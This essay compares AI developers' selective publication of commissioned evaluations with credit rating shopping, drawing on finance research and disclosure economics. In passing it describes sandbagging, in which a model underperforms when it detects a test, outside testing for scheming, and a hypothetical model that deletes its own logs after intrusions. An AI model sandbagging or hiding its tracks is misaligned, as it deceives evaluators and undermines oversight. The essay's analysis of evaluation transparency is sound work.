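# Selective release of commissioned AI evaluation results, compared with unpublished preliminary credit ratings

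## Paid ratings, commissioned AI evaluations and the meaning of selective release

Selective release means publishing some commissioned results and withholding others because of what they show. It can happen whenever an organisation asks outsiders to evaluate it and controls whether their findings are published. In the bond market, a company can ask several credit rating agencies for a provisional view of its debt, hire the one that rates it best, and leave the other views unpublished. In artificial intelligence, a developer that invites outside experts to test a new model can often decide which of their findings to publish, and sometimes whether to disclose that a test took place. Economists call the bond-market practice rating shopping and have studied it in some detail, but the AI practice is newer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates the company's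 support for independent testing before release to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

### Bond ratings and who pays for them

A bond is a loan that investors make to a company or a government. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), likens it to an IOU in which the borrower, or issuer, legally commits to pay interest and, in most cases, to return the original sum when the bond comes due.

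Buyers of debt want to know how likely the issuer is to repay it. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of that likelihood, usually expressed in letters. A typical scale runs from AAA at the top to D, for default, and the SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* puts the border between "investment grade" and riskier "speculative" debt just below BBB-. The letters rank borrowers relative to one another without giving a probability of default, and debt with the top grade sometimes defaults.

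Agencies add plus and minus signs to many of the letters, and the smallest step between ratings is called a notch. ACT Wiki's *Notch*, an entry in a reference work for corporate treasurers, gives the move from BBB to BBB+ as its example. A small step can be worth a lot of money because, as S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) explains, more creditworthy issuers can generally offer lower interest. On a $500 million bond, a tenth of a percentage point of interest is $500,000 a year. The notch between BBB- and BB+ matters more than some others because it separates investment grade from speculative grade, a line that large investors may use in their rules about what they can buy.

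Investors need credit ratings, but issuers usually pay for them. John Moody started the rating business in 1909 by charging investors, and the agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, according to a history from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. They switched partly because once one investor has paid for a rating, others can use it for free. Cole and Cooley (2023) modelled both arrangements in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* and found that charging investors is efficient if the market can overcome this free riding, but otherwise produces too little information. S&P, one of the three largest agencies, defends its own practice of charging issuers by arguing that an agency that does not depend on subscribers can publish its ratings free to everyone.

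*The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) traces how US regulators made Moody's, S&P and Fitch central to the American bond market by requiring financial institutions to use the judgments of particular agencies. Issuers therefore have good reason to get a rating, but can choose from only a few large agencies.

Before hiring an agency, an issuer can obtain a preliminary rating, the agency's provisional view of the planned debt. If the issuer then goes elsewhere, investors may never see that rating. Here, "shadow rating" means an unpublished preliminary rating. Some banks also use the term for in-house models that imitate the agencies' grades for borrowers without a public rating, and some analysts use it for informal or partial estimates of a borrower's standing. The partial estimates resemble the "Credit Opinions" in Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2022), which omit one or more characteristics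 of a full rating. None of these uses implies that an issuer saw an unwelcome grade and discarded it.

### What outside evaluators of AI do

AI developers test their own models before release, and several also invite outsiders to test them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the aim of this outside testing as "additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety mitigations". A mitigation is a safeguard, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

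The developer usually gives the evaluator access to an early version of the model through a software connection. The evaluator sets the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or planning a laboratory procedure, scores its attempts, and writes up what the scores imply about risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with a proposal for reform, reports that evaluators typically have a few weeks at most, and often only days.

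OpenAI arranged for outside organisations to test GPT-5, released in August 2025, on long autonomous work, scheming (covertly pursuing aims the user does not share), planning for biological laboratory work and offensive hacking. The biology and cybersecurity testers used versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which may contain signs of deception that are absent from the final answer.

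Some outside work involves no independent testing. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff first trained versions of it to be as dangerous as they could make them, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few others had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method and results. It recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. On other occasions, it has asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice.

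*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between assessments that confirm the developer's own tests, those that probe its safety claims with different methods, and those that provide expertise its staff lack. The last kind is mostly for internal use, so its absence from the public record is weak evidence of anything, and counting it among unpublished evaluations would exaggerate the extent of selective release.

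"Commissioned evaluation" here means any assessment of an AI model or its developer by an outside body at the developer's invitation, whether paid or unpaid. The term excludes tests of a public product that academics or customers run on their own initiative, because they can publish the results without permission. It is broader than "audit", which Brundage and colleagues define as a systematic, evidence-based check of whether an organisation's stated information is accurate or whether it meets applicable standards.

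The field is small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) concentrates on how much work a model can do on its own, including AI research. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that it had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, with perhaps 15 to 20 staff, tests for deception and scheming. Irregular tests hacking ability. SecureBio works on biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that do similar work. The UK institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the US center has far fewer resources. Developers take part voluntarily, and tests that either body runs at a developer's invitation also count as commissioned evaluations.

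Payment arrangements for AI evaluations vary more than those for bond ratings. Private evaluators rely on philanthropy and payments from AI companies, while the institutes use public funds. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and says that some decline it and that no payment depends on the result. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues think this dependence may discourage findings that could jeopardize an evaluator's future access. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who have direct experience of this relationship and an interest in better terms.

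Most published results appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model, usually at release. The card for OpenAI's o1 model, for example, included Apollo's scheming tests and METR's autonomy tests, according to OpenAI's report to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Evaluators also publish their own reports, but OpenAI reviews and approves those about its models first. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors. This makes it hard for readers to ask the assessors questions.

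### Selective release and its neighbours

Release is selective when a developer withholds results "because of what they show". To test for this, suppose that a withheld result had come out the other way and everything else had stayed the same. If the developer would then have published it, the release was selective. In statistical terms, the probability of publication depends on the result. A developer that never publishes any outside evaluation is secretive, but its release is not selective. Release is also not selective if a developer publishes whatever its evaluators finish by launch day and leaves out the rest, provided that evaluations with unfavourable results do not take longer to finish.

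Security can justify withholding part of an evaluation, because one that finds a dangerous ability may contain instructions that nobody should publish. A developer can remove those instructions, such as a laboratory protocol, and still publish the score, so that readers learn the finding. If the developer also withholds the score, but would have published a reassuring one, the release is selective even if the motive is good.

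Critics of outside testing have several complaints that are easy to confuse. Brundage and colleagues write about companies "shopping for favorable auditors", negative findings being "softened or withheld", and "rubber stamping". These phrases cover four different acts, by different people at different times.

**Choosing the evaluator.** A developer might talk to two security firms before launching a coding model. One proposes six weeks of attacks on the model's safeguards, and the other proposes a two-day quiz. The developer hires the second firm and publishes everything it finds. It has withheld no results, because nobody ran the harder test. Rating shopping is worse in this respect because the issuer sees the agencies' provisional grades before choosing among them, so turning an agency down also suppresses a result.

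The simplest form of selective release, and the closest counterpart to the shadow rating, is withholding a whole result. Suppose a developer commissions one team to test whether its model could help make a pathogen and another to test whether the model deceives users. The pathogen result is reassuring, so the developer includes it in the system card. The deception result is bad, and the developer publishes neither the finding nor the team's name, though every sentence in the card is true.

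A developer can publish an evaluation's results but cut or soften some of them. For example, an evaluator might report that a model broke into seven of ten practice networks and twice deleted the logs of what it had done. If the developer's summary includes the break-ins but omits the deletions, that is selective release on a smaller scale, since one report can contain many results. If the summary instead described the deletions as "some unexpected file operations", the result would be public in weakened form, which is a different fault. In both cases, readers at least know that an evaluation took place and whom to ask about it.

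**Leniency by the evaluator.** An evaluator that hopes for next year's contract might give the model two attempts at each task instead of its usual ten, which lowers the score. If the developer publishes the full report, it has withheld nothing, and it may not know that the evaluator was lenient. The equivalent in finance is rating catering, in which an agency loosens its judgment to win or keep a client. The SEC warns investors about this incentive.

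Remedies for leniency do little about selection. S&P separates the staff who negotiate fees from the analysts and has committees vote on ratings, which may well protect the analysts' judgment. But honest agencies still disagree, and an issuer that can see several of their opinions can still publish only the highest. Conversely, a rule requiring every result to be published would not make a lenient evaluator stricter.

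Outside readers can't always tell softening from leniency, because both can produce the same published text. A developer softens a report by asking for a milder sentence, whereas an evaluator is lenient if it writes that sentence unprompted because it expects the request.

### When a low score is the good one

A bond issuer wants a high grade, whereas an AI developer wants a high score on tests of usefulness, such as how many programming problems a model solves, and usually a low score on tests of dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the case of a developer whose model falls narrowly below a danger threshold for autonomous AI research, and recommends that outsiders repeat those tests. Under developers' own safety policies, a model that crosses the threshold needs extra safeguards and a further risk assessment. A score just below the threshold spares the developer that work,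 much as a grade just inside investment grade helps a bond issuer.

The same result can be both favourable and unfavourable. METR's time horizon measures how long a task, timed by how long a skilled person would need, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A long horizon attracts customers but also suggests that the model could do more harm unsupervised. A high hacking score worries a regulator but might please a company that sells security tools. Here, a result is "favourable" if it supports the claim the developer wants to make about the model or spares the developer a burden. Whether a high score is favourable therefore has to be decided for each test.

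The effect of careless testing also depends on what is being tested. It makes a model look worse on a usefulness test, and the developer will complain, but on a test of dangerous capability it makes the model look safer. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, also makes the model look safer. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A low danger score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testing was not thorough enough to find it, and the developer has no commercial reason to find out which.

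## How unpublished preliminary ratings let issuers drop a rater

Analysts associate rating shopping most closely with structured finance, in which an investment bank pools mortgages, company loans or other debts and sells claims on the borrowers' payments as securities. The bank divides those claims into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the highest only after wiping out everything beneath it, so the top tranche of a pool of risky loans can be fairly safe. Tranches of a pool of home loans are called mortgage-backed securities. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, applies the same layering to a pool of bonds, company loans or tranches from earlier deals.

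*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that structured finance accounted for over $11 trillion of US debt in December 2008. Banks typically structured their deals so that 70% to 85% of the securities were rated AAA. In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of them from AAA, and economists began to ask whether ratings shopping had inflated the original ratings.

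### From deal data to a hired agency

The issuer of a CDO is a legal shell that holds the pool, so the underwriter, the investment bank arranging the deal, approaches the agencies. The SEC's proposed rule *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009) accordingly defines ratings shopping as something a company "or someone acting on its behalf" may do.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, reconstructed this process from the agencies' documents and from conversations with current and former agency staff and former bankers. The underwriter sent the large agencies a proposed structure and the legal documents. Each agency used its own model to assess the pool and determine how much of the deal could be AAA, then gave the underwriter a preliminary indication. The underwriter's staff stayed in close touch with the analysts throughout.

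Suppose a bank has pooled $500 million of company loans and wants to sell 80% of the deal as AAA. One agency's model supports 80% and another's only 74%. The bank can argue with the stricter agency's analysts and tell them what their rival has indicated. S&P and Moody's did not discuss deals with each other, so the bank controlled what each knew of the other's view. The bank can also cut the AAA tranche to 74%, but $30 million of the debt would then be harder to sell. Or it can drop the stricter agency. Until the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the unwanted rating hidden.

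The agencies' pay depended heavily on that last decision. Griffin and colleagues put the typical fee for rating a new deal of average size at $500,000, using S&P's 2007 price list. An agency the bank dropped received only the contract-breaking fee. The agency it hired went on to monitor the deal, but new ratings brought the largest fees. An analyst who held out for a smaller AAA tranche therefore risked losing most of the income from that deal, and perhaps the bank's next deal as well.

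Two former Moody's managers described the consequences to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the group that rated CDOs backed by other securities, said that he had managed to refuse only one deal, which was particularly questionable, and that the banker then went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said that underwriters also threatened to drop an agency to gain leverage in any dispute. The banker in Kolchinsky's account was shopping for ratings. An agency that gives in to the threat Witt described is catering, and the bank then has no unfavourable rating to hide.

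Investors saw little of this. A CDO's prospectus, which describes the deal to buyers, often listed the agencies that would rate the deal and the grades they would give, but it did not have to name an agency that had refused to give those grades. The SEC wrote in 2009 that it was concerned investors "have not been informed about this practice", and proposed that issuers disclose preliminary ratings in certain circumstances.

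Neither investors nor the public see a preliminary rating that a bank has dropped. The private ratings that some insurers hold on debt in their portfolios are also unpublished, but the agency completes them and gives them to selected investors, including the buyer of the debt. An issuer could shop for a private rating too, but the insurer would then have the rating the issuer chose.

### Why structured products made it easier

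In 2006 Mark Adelson, a structured finance analyst at the bank Nomura, wrote that rating shopping rarely involved corporate, government or municipal bonds but was common in securitization. One reason is that a company has usually existed for years before it sells a particular bond, so its earlier debts may already have ratings, whereas a new CDO has no such history. If an agency has publicly rated a company BBB, the company gains little by hiding that agency's view of its next bond.

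A bank can also redesign a CDO to suit an agency by moving the boundary between two tranches, which is much quicker than, for example, an airline changing its revenue to get a better bond rating. The agencies published their methods, so banks could work out in advance roughly what each would accept. Griffin and colleagues found signs that banks built their deals around Moody's model in particular. The AAA share of the finished deals differed from the share that Moody's model implied by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 points for S&P's model.

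Issuers benefit from shopping for ratings only if agencies disagree, and the agencies disagreed a great deal on CDOs. The two main inputs to their models were the probability that each loan in the pool would default and the default correlation, which is the tendency of loans to default together. If loans default independently, the losses on a large pool are fairly predictable and most of the deal can be rated AAA. If they all depend on house prices, a single slump can cause losses even in the top tranche. Griffin and colleagues studied 716 CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P, and found that the two agencies differed by an average of 30.3% on the probability of default and 57.2% on correlation.

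Benmelech and Dlugosz describe a case in which S&P seems to have won business because of one assumption in its rating model. The model, used for CDOs backed by company debt, assumed that defaults in different industries were uncorrelated. In 2005, analysts at the bank Wachovia called the assumption outdated and implausible, and said it was no surprise that S&P dominated that part of the market. In December 2005, S&P updated its criteria and put 35 tranches from 18 deals on watch, a warning that their ratings might change. Fourteen of the 18 deals had ratings from S&P alone, which Adelson took as a probable sign of ratings shopping.

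He may have been right, but the case does not show that anyone suppressed a preliminary rating. A banker who had read the published criteria could have gone straight to S&P without asking Moody's for an opinion. Buyers would have been misled about as badly, but a disclosure rule would not have helped them, because there would have been no preliminary rating to disclose.

### Inferring shopping from the ratings that remain

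Researchers mostly cannot see the ratings that issuers dropped, so they try to infer them from which agencies published ratings of a security, the grades those agencies gave, the interest investors demanded and how the security performed.

Suppose two honest agencies rate a security, and each is equally likely to be one notch too high or one notch too low, independently of the other. If the issuer publishes both ratings, the errors cancel out on average. If it publishes only the higher one, that rating is too high three times out of four, and the average inflation is half a notch. With three such agencies, publishing only the best rating inflates it by three-quarters of a notch on average. So in a market where two ratings are normal, securities with only one should on average turn out worse than their grades suggest.

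Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches, mostly mortgage securities, that made up the pools of 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. They knew which agencies had rated each tranche at issue and how the ratings had changed by January 2008, but not which other agencies the issuer had approached. About 6% of the tranches had one rating, 59% had two, 27% had three, and the rest had none.

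When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same type and year, they found a pattern consistent with shopping. Tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and their downgrades were about 1.8 notches more severe than those of tranches with two ratings. Tranches rated only by S&P did worst. An earlier Nomura study, covering 1990 to 2001, had also found that asset-backed securities rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded. The raw figures in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data show the opposite pattern, with downgrades for 12.8% of tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. They suggested that more complex securities, which are easier to misjudge, may have needed more ratings to sell.

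A result that changes sign when researchers add controls deserves some caution, and other regression results don't fit the shopping explanation well. Tranches with three ratings were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two, although a security approved by three agencies should have been the safest. Among AAA tranches, having a single rating raised the probability of a downgrade by 13.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but by a statistically insignificant 7.7 points in another. Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves doubted that shopping explained the collapse, because most tranches had ratings from two or three agencies.

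He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, measured actual losses on mortgage-backed securities, which do not depend on an agency's decision to downgrade. Below AAA, single-rated tranches lost more than those with several ratings. The interest that investors initially demanded predicted losses on single-rated tranches but not on the others, while ratings explained less about single-rated tranches, as one would expect if buyers suspected that a pessimistic rating was missing and assessed the risk themselves. But 93% of AAA tranches had two or three AAA ratings, which left issuers much less room to hide a main agency's dissenting view.

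Mählmann's *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?* treats Moody's and S&P as the "mandatory agencies" for corporate bonds in the United States and Fitch as the optional third. Using issuers rated by all three, Mählmann examined whether Fitch's average grades differ from the others because issuers add Fitch only when they expect a more favourable view. A more generous Fitch scale would produce the same gap in averages. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because a company that expects a poor grade from Fitch can choose not to request one, which leaves no Fitch rating to compare. As with the CDO bankers who read S&P's criteria, the selection may happen before any agency has produced a preliminary rating.

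When a company has sold several bonds, however, its past ratings show which agencies tend to rate it favourably. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2010) used these ratings to estimate how much higher or lower each agency tended to rate a given firm than other agencies did. A firm's new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that tended to rate it higher, and the pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating. This method avoids the weak point of the comparisons in structured finance, which assume that single-rated bonds are otherwise similar to the rest. The results also show that the practice extends to ordinary corporate bonds, which Adelson had thought largely free of it.

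Kronlund also found that issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. This is the closest to direct evidence of an issuer withholding a rating, because the rating eventually appeared and its date could be compared with the sale. Buyers did not have the rating when they were deciding what to pay, though it would not count as a shadow rating because it later became public. The effects were strongest for complex bonds that are harder to rate. Kronlund found that bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, but that investors took the bias into account.

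Evidence from other studies of corporate bonds is mixed. Griffin and colleagues report that Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found some evidence of shopping near the border between investment grade and speculative grade. Becker and Milbourn found no evidence of shopping, though their study of Fitch's growth is more directly relevant to catering.

### How much was shopping and how much was catering

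Shopping and catering both raise published grades. Under pure shopping, every agency keeps to its standards, so two AAA ratings should be better evidence of credit quality than one, whereas under catering the second AAA may mean only that another agency relaxed its standards.

Griffin and colleagues compared the two explanations using 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, which included $1.80 trillion of AAA tranches. Moody's and S&P had both rated 84.7% of that AAA debt. Although their assumptions were far apart, both agencies gave AAA to 96.3%, by value, of the tranches that both had rated and at least one had rated AAA.

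Investors seem to have believed that issuers shopped for ratings. They demanded 5.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more interest on AAA tranches if only one of the two agencies had rated the deal, and 8.8 more if that agency was S&P. In a smaller sample with better price data, the extra interest for having only one rating was 4.0 basis points. The interest saved made a second rating worth about $1.5 million to the seller of an average-sized deal, roughly three times what the rating cost. A bank that could get a second AAA rating would normally have bought it, so investors had reason to be suspicious when it was missing.

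The suspicion proved wrong, at least for these securities. By June 2010, S&P was about half as likely to have downgraded the deals it had rated without Moody's as the deals both had rated. Griffin and colleagues also looked at events of default, which are breaches of conditions in the prospectus, such as a failure to pay interest in full. After they allowed for the risk investors perceived at the outset, the odds of such an event for single-rated deals were 0.37 times the odds for dual-rated deals. Deals that Moody's had rated without S&P showed no difference in later downgrades.

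This is the reverse of what Benmelech and Dlugosz found, perhaps partly because the two teams studied different securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz tracked the securities inside CDOs until January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Griffin and colleagues tracked the CDOs' own tranches for more than two years longer. Their result held when they repeated the analysis on the type of CDO that Benmelech and Dlugosz had used. Both findings can be true if issuers shopped for ratings on some mortgage securities while agencies relaxed their standards for the CDOs built from them. But single-rated CDOs were only 11.1% of the sample and may have been unusual in ways that the controls missed.

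Griffin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of catering in the 716 deals for which they had both agencies' assumptions. They built a close copy of S&P's model and ran each deal through it twice, once with S&P's assumptions and once with Moody's. The share of the deal that the model allowed to be rated AAA differed between the two runs by an average of six percentage points. A junior tranche might be only 2% to 5% of a CDO, so a gap of that size could decide whether a whole tranche deserved its grade. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of cases.

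The agencies reached the same published grade by departing from their models. If S&P's model supported an AAA share of 70% and S&P approved 80%, it had adjusted upwards by ten percentage points. Such adjustments can be legitimate, for example when a CDO has a skilled manager and the model doesn't account for this. But they were larger when the competitor's model allowed more AAA. When Moody's model allowed ten points more than S&P's, S&P adjusted upwards by about seven points, after controlling for the deal's risk and type. When S&P's model allowed ten points more than Moody's, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5.

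One innocent explanation for this pattern is that S&P's analysts knew something about the loans that their own model missed and Moody's model captured. The data offer some support for this, because S&P's departures from its model followed the difference between the two models even when S&P's was the more generous, which competitive pressure alone would not explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks were sizing their tranches to fit Moody's model, which would produce the same pattern, but they could not rule out the innocent explanation from the departures alone.

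Deals with large adjustments held up worse than the rest, though they should have done as well if the adjustments reflected real knowledge. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between deals) in S&P's adjustment raised the odds of a later S&P downgrade by 93%. For Moody's, the increase was between 32% and 42%. When S&P had originally judged the loans riskier than Moody's had, it also tended to downgrade the deal further than Moody's did. Each agency seems to have returned to its first opinion once the securities had been sold and the pressure to match a competitor had eased. Investors had not demanded extra interest for the adjustments, presumably because they could not see them.

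This is good evidence that agencies catered, but it shows little about how often banks dropped them. All 716 deals had ratings from both agencies, so the sample could not include a deal that S&P refused to rate and the bank then took elsewhere. The study tests pure shopping only by comparing single-rated with dual-rated deals, and the single-rated group is small and possibly unusual.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, reached a similar view of catering by studying Fitch's growth into a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch's presence grew, the older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the interest investors demanded, and predicted default less well. Adding a flattering Fitch rating does not itself change how Moody's or S&P rates an issuer, so the change in the older agencies' ratings is easier to explain by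 looser standards.

According to Griffin and colleagues' summary of earlier work by He, Qian and Strahan, large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received more favourable ratings than small ones, but their securities later did worse. The reason is harder to identify here. Agencies might have been lenient towards large issuers to keep their business, or large issuers might have been better at finding the agency that viewed their deals favourably. Buyers demanded more interest on large issuers' deals, so some buyers had noticed the extra risk.

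The studies suggest that catering explains more of the inflation than shopping does for AAA tranches of CDOs, where nearly every deal had two matching grades. Shopping is more plausible for mortgage securities below AAA and for corporate bonds with a single rating. None of the studies divides the total inflation between the two, and a clean division may not be possible. As Griffin and colleagues point out, agencies feel pressure to cater because issuers can shop. A bank that never dropped an agency might still have got better ratings because the agencies knew it could drop them.

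The studies also don't show how often issuers drop a preliminary rating. The proportion of securities with a single rating, 6% in one sample and 11% in another, is a poor measure of this. Some of those issuers may have approached only one agency and so had no other rating to drop, while issuers with two good ratings may have concealed a third agency's refusal. The deal that Kolchinsky turned down ended up with two AAA ratings, so a count of ratings would have included it among the securities that had passed two independent checks.

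Rating shopping continued after the crisis, according to Calvin Wong, the chief credit officer of Morningstar Credit Ratings. *SEC Urged to Do More to Reform Credit Rating Process* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2014) quotes him telling an industry conference that year, "Rating shopping is alive and well." Wong was well placed to know, but he worked for a smaller agency that competed for the same business, and he gave no count of cases in the published remark.

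## Why readers cannot discount a result they do not know exists

Investors who know that issuers shop for ratings can assume that a published rating is somewhat too high. To judge by how much, they need to know how many other agencies the issuer approached, and issuers seldom tell them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, as saying that the market does not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

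### How far the best of several results misleads

Suppose that several equally good evaluators measure the same property of an AI model, and that their errors are independent and normally distributed. If the developer publishes only the better of two results, that result is too favourable by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of one evaluator's error. The average rises to 0.85 for the best of three results and 1.16 for the best of five.

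On a test of hacking ability, the lowest score is usually the most favourable. If the model's true success rate is 50% and scores have a standard deviation of six percentage points, a single evaluator will report 50% on average. The lowest of three scores will average about 45%, and the lowest of five about 43%. This happens even though every evaluator is honest and competent and the published score is real.

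A reader who knows there were three evaluators can add the five points back. The corrected figure is right on average, with a typical error of about 0.75 standard deviations. That error is larger than the 0.58 for the average of all three results, but smaller than the error of a single result from a developer that commissioned only one. So once the number of evaluators is public, concealing the other scores does limited damage.

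Without that number, the reader has to guess. If half of all developers commission one evaluation and half commission five, and the published reports look the same, the average bias is about 3.5 points. Adding 3.5 points to every score corrects the average, but it makes the first group's models look more dangerous than they are and leaves the second group's scores 3.5 points too low.

These figures overstate the bias if the evaluators make the same mistakes. Two teams that use the same flawed set of practice networks will tend to make similar errors, so their results will differ less and the developer will gain less by choosing between them. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the bias shrinks by about 30%, although the shared mistake remains in whichever result the developer publishes. The same arithmetic applies when a developer privately enters several near-identical versions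 of a model on a public leaderboard and lists only the best score. It does not apply when evaluators measure different things. If a developer publishes a reassuring pathogen result and withholds a bad result on deception, correcting the pathogen score will not reveal the deception result.

### Why silence should give a bad result away

Economists have an argument, called unraveling, that readers can protect themselves even when developers are free to withhold results. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, trace it to Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

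In a simple model, every developer has one evaluation result between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), with all values equally likely. If every developer stays silent, readers can only assume the average, 0.5, so any developer with a result above 0.5 would do better to publish. Once those developers publish, the ones still silent have results between 0 and 0.5, and readers lower their estimate of them to 0.25. That gives every developer above 0.25 a reason to publish, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and so on. The process stops only when readers treat silence as the worst possible result, and at that point no developer gains by withholding a better one.

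To discount unpublished results, readers have to know that each developer has a result. The developer must also be unable to fake one, because a published score of 0.9 is uninformative if anyone can invent it. A rating that the agency itself publishes meets this second condition. So does an evaluator's own report, but a developer's paraphrase of that report meets it less well.

Publication also has to be free. Suppose it costs a developer the equivalent of 0.1 on the scale, perhaps because its staff must remove dangerous instructions from the report. Unraveling then stops at 0.2. Silent developers have an average result of 0.1, so a developer with exactly 0.2 would gain 0.1 in reputation by publishing, the same as the cost. The worst fifth of results stays hidden, even though readers know those results exist.

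Readers must also notice when a developer hasn't released a result, and draw the right conclusion. If half of them don't notice and keep assuming 0.5, unraveling stops at one third. Attentive readers estimate a silent developer's result at 0.17 and inattentive readers at 0.5, for an average of 0.33, so a developer with a result of 0.3 would rather stay silent.

The last condition is that readers agree on which results are good, and they may not agree about a measure such as METR's time horizon. A developer could withhold a time horizon because it was too long or too short, so readers have no single worst case to assume.

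### How doubt about existence protects bad results

*Test Design*, a paper on how sellers choose what to measure and what to disclose, gives the example of a PhD student who submits a paper to a journal before applying for academic jobs. She tells employers if the journal invites her to revise and resubmit the paper, but she can say nothing if the journal rejects it. An employer then cannot distinguish her from a student who never submitted a paper.

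Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the analysis for company managers whose investors do not know whether a silent manager has bad information or none. Both papers found that managers then publish good news and withhold bad news, and that investors cannot assume the worst about every silent manager because some have nothing to report.

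The same scale from 0 to 1 shows how much this protects bad results. A developer now has a result with probability p and otherwise has none. Readers know p but do not know which developers have results. Developers withhold any result below some threshold, t, so a silent developer belongs to one of two groups. Some have no result, and their average quality is 0.5. The others have a result below t, and their average is t/2. Readers estimate a silent developer at the average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

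[(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this estimate has to equal t. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If half of all developers have a result, the threshold is 0.41, and 41% of existing results stay hidden. If 90% have one, the threshold is 0.24.

| Share of developers with a result | Threshold below which they withhold it | Withheld results per 1,000 developers | Share of silent developers with a hidden result |
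|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 207 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 250 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 216 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90 | 90% |

As outside evaluation becomes more common, a developer with a bad result finds it harder to hide. But more developers also have results to hide, so the number of withheld results rises until three quarters of developers have been evaluated.

When half of developers have results, readers in this example estimate every silent developer at 0.41, which is correct for the group as a whole. But the silent developers that are hiding a result have an average result of 0.21, and those with no result have an average quality of 0.5. Because some developers hide their results, readers underrate the ones that never had an evaluation.

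Jung and Kwon also describe how a withheld result can come to light. Suppose a developer has a result of 0.3 and stays silent because readers estimate it at 0.41. Users then discover a fault in the model, and readers lower their estimate to 0.2. The developer now gains by publishing the 0.3, which is above the new estimate. If the result is dated before the fault became known, publishing it also reveals that the developer had withheld it.

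If readers learn which developers have a result, but not what the results are, they can separate the silent developers into two groups. They estimate those with no result at 0.5. For those with a result, p is 1 and the formula gives a threshold of zero. Unraveling is then complete, so disclosing that a result exists has the same effect as disclosing the result.

That conclusion depends on the same conditions as unraveling. Publication must be free and believable, and readers must agree on what counts as good, check whether a result exists, and distrust a developer that withholds one. The information about which results exist must also be complete. If 90% of developers have a result and a public list includes a random 90% of those, only 47% of the developers missing from the list have one. Readers therefore have less reason to suspect an unlisted developer that publishes nothing than they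 would without the list. An unlisted developer with a result would withhold anything below 0.42, compared with 0.24 without the list. The list still cuts the hidden share of all results from 24% to about 4%. But if developers can choose which evaluations stay off it, they will leave off the ones they expect to go badly, and the benefit will be smaller.

### Investors who take ratings at face value

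Economists who model rating shopping disagree about how much investors understand. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) asked why rating inflation became a serious problem only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, the issuer shops among the forecasts, and investors do not correct for this shopping. They concluded that the growing complexity of the assets triggered the problem.

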